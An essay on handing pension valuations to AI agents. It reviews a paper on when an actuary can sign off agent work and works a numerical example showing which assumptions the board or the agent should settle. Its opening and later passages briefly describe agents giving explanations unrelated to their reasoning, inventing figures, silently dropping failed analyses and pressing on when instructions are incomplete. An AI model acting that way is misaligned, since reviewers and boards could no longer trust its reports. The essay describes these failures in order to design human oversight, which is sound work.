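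*Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026) examines what an actuary must do before signing. Actuaries have always relied on colleagues' work, which is reasonable because a colleague can explain why she chose an assumption, makes the kinds of mistakes that other actuaries know how to spot, and has the same professional duties. An AI agent may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. It can also invent a figure in fluent prose or silently leave out an analysis that failed.

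The paper therefore sets three conditions for a meaningful signature.

- Another person must be able to reproduce every number by running ordinary code on the same data, without the agent.
- The signer must be able to trace each important judgement to the point where it entered the work, such as an instruction, a setting or a recorded decision by the agent.
- The signer must have the time, skill and tools to change a judgement and see the change carry through to the final report.

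In a pension valuation, an actuary who met these conditions could find out whether the 7% rate came from a board resolution, last year's spreadsheet or the agent itself. She would look in the record of the run, because the paper does not count the agent's explanations as evidence. She could then change the rate to 6.5% and check that the liability, the contribution and the wording of the report all changed with it.

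The paper also distinguishes levels of delegation. At one level, the agent brings every judgement to a person before continuing. At the next, it completes the valuation and a person reviews the result. At the highest, the result goes into use without anyone reviewing it item by item. The paper considers this incompatible with signing an important opinion. The main danger is that an organisation drifts from one level to another without noticing, as actuaries who have found no errors for months start to approve whatever they are given. To prevent this, the paper recommends setting minimum review times and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

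These safeguards are sensible, but *Who Signs the Opinion?* contains no experiments testing whether they work. Its author builds AI tools for actuaries, and its examples come from insurance reserves. Seeded errors would also be a poor test of whether a reviewer notices a value judgement, because a valuation at a 7% discount rate contains no mistake to catch.

Professional discipline is a weak form of accountability for the discount rate. An association can punish an actuary who breaks its standards, but those standards accept that two actuaries may reasonably choose different rates. The actuary can answer for the calculation, the quality of the evidence and telling the board what she thinks of its rate, but the board has to answer to voters and members for choosing it.

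### One valuation, delegated

Suppose a city owes a pension of $8,000 a year to each of 1,000 workers who are about to retire, and has set aside $74.8 million. It asks an AI agent to value the pensions and calculate next year's payment towards any shortfall. With a discount rate of 7%, and one payment to each retiree at the end of every year for 20 years, the liability is $84.8 million. The shortfall is $10 million, which costs $0.94 million a year to pay off over 20 years. The table shows what happens when one setting changes and everything else stays the same.

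| Change | Result | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 5.5% | Liability of $95.6 million | The board, in the instructions |
| Shortfall paid off over 10 years | Payment of $1.42 million a year | The board, in the instructions |
| Pensions paid at the end of each month | Liability of $87.4 million | The agent, from the plan's rules |
| Pensions last 22 years on average | Liability of $88.5 million | The agent, from the plan's records |
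| Pensions rise by 2% a year if the board agrees | Liability of $98.6 million | The board, when the agent asks |

The agent's instructions should state the purpose of the valuation, the discount rate, the period for paying off the shortfall and the safe yield for the second liability figure. They should also say who approved each setting and when. Both the discount rate and the repayment period divide costs between current and future taxpayers, and the agent cannot learn from the plan's files which division is right.

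The agent can settle the payment dates and how long pensions last, because the rules and records provide evidence for both. It should report each choice, the alternative it rejected and the effect on the liability. Together, the two corrections raise the liability to $91.3 million and the shortfall from $10 million to $16.5 million, with the discount rate still at 7%. A setting can therefore have a large effect on the result without involving a value judgement.

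The agent should stop and ask when it reaches the last row. If the plan's rules say that the board "may" raise pensions each year, the agent can't tell from the records whether the board will, or whether today's taxpayers should pay for increases that nobody has promised. Leaving the increases out makes the plan look cheaper, and the cost of any that the board later grants will fall on later budgets. The agent should also stop if last year's report uses 7% but the board's minutes give 6.75%, a rate that would put the liability at $86.4 million. In general, it should ask when its evidence can't settle a choice and the choice would foreseeably move a substantial cost from one group to another.

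If the agent asks only "Which rate should I use?", people are likely to answer "the usual one". When it asks, it should give the results for both options and say who would pay more under each, much as Schurz's conditional recommendations do. If nobody replies, it should return both results and recommend neither.

The city can't rely on the agent to remember any of this, since agents often carry on when their instructions are incomplete. *Who Signs the Opinion?* argues that software outside the model has to enforce such limits. The city could leave the rate blank in its valuation program and set the program not to run until someone enters a rate, a name and a date.

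A test in the May bulletin shows why the blank is useful. Simon Hatzesberger and Iris Nonneman had five models extract discount rates from the annual reports of three European insurers, 20 times each, and every model got every rate right. An agent will therefore probably read the 7% in last year's report correctly, but it may then treat that rate as an instruction.

Some actuaries would delegate less. In the same bulletin, Shane Leib lists setting assumptions among the tasks where AI should only check a human's work. Under his rule, the actuary would estimate how long pensions last and the agent would check her estimate for problems. This would take more of her time, but she would form her own opinion before seeing the agent's comments.

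### Too many choices and too few readers

A full valuation involves far more choices than this example, and nobody could list them all in a prompt. The Actuarial Standards Board groups the assumptions in a pension valuation into 11 types, such as inflation, retirement ages and deaths, and doesn't require a more refined assumption if the actuary expects it to make no material difference. An agent could follow a similar rule by reporting small choices in a file and bringing only the large or contested ones to a person. An actuary with two hours to review the agent's decisions has 20 minutes for each if there are six but only one minute for each if there are 120, and *Who Signs the Opinion?* warns that she will end up clicking through the longer list.

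A reporting rule based only on a plan's total liability would miss some value judgements. The factor that converts a yearly pension into a lump sum may hardly affect that total if few people choose lump sums, but it determines how much each of them receives. The instructions should also require the agent to report choices that have a large effect on a small group.

Readers may ignore what an actuary discloses. Haveman (2024) told Minnesota's legislative pension commission that the state's actuaries had warned for years that the assumed return was too high and that it "deviates materially" from their standards. Lawmakers and boards eventually lowered it, which Haveman praised, but the warnings alone hadn't been enough. According to McCaulay, Thomas Lowman proposed model legislation on how plans are run as a better answer than more disclosure. A board could also be required to vote each year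 on a specific alternative to its rate, after seeing the contributions at both rates. If trustees ignored the second figure, the vote would put that on record.

Deciding what to disclose is a value judgement. The Actuarial Standards Board required every funding valuation to show the liability discounted at a safe yield, but not the yearly cost of new pensions at the same yield. It received 67 comment letters on the first of three drafts, 19 on the second and 7 on the third. Reason Foundation's *A chance to enter a new era of financial transparency* reports that many letters came from plan officials, unions and pension groups, most of them opposed. Several people asked the board to make the liability figure optional, and it refused.

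The letters show that interested groups could object, but nobody with the same resources wrote on behalf of the taxpayers of the 2040s. The standard is public, however, so a trustee can see which figures it leaves out and ask her actuary to calculate them.
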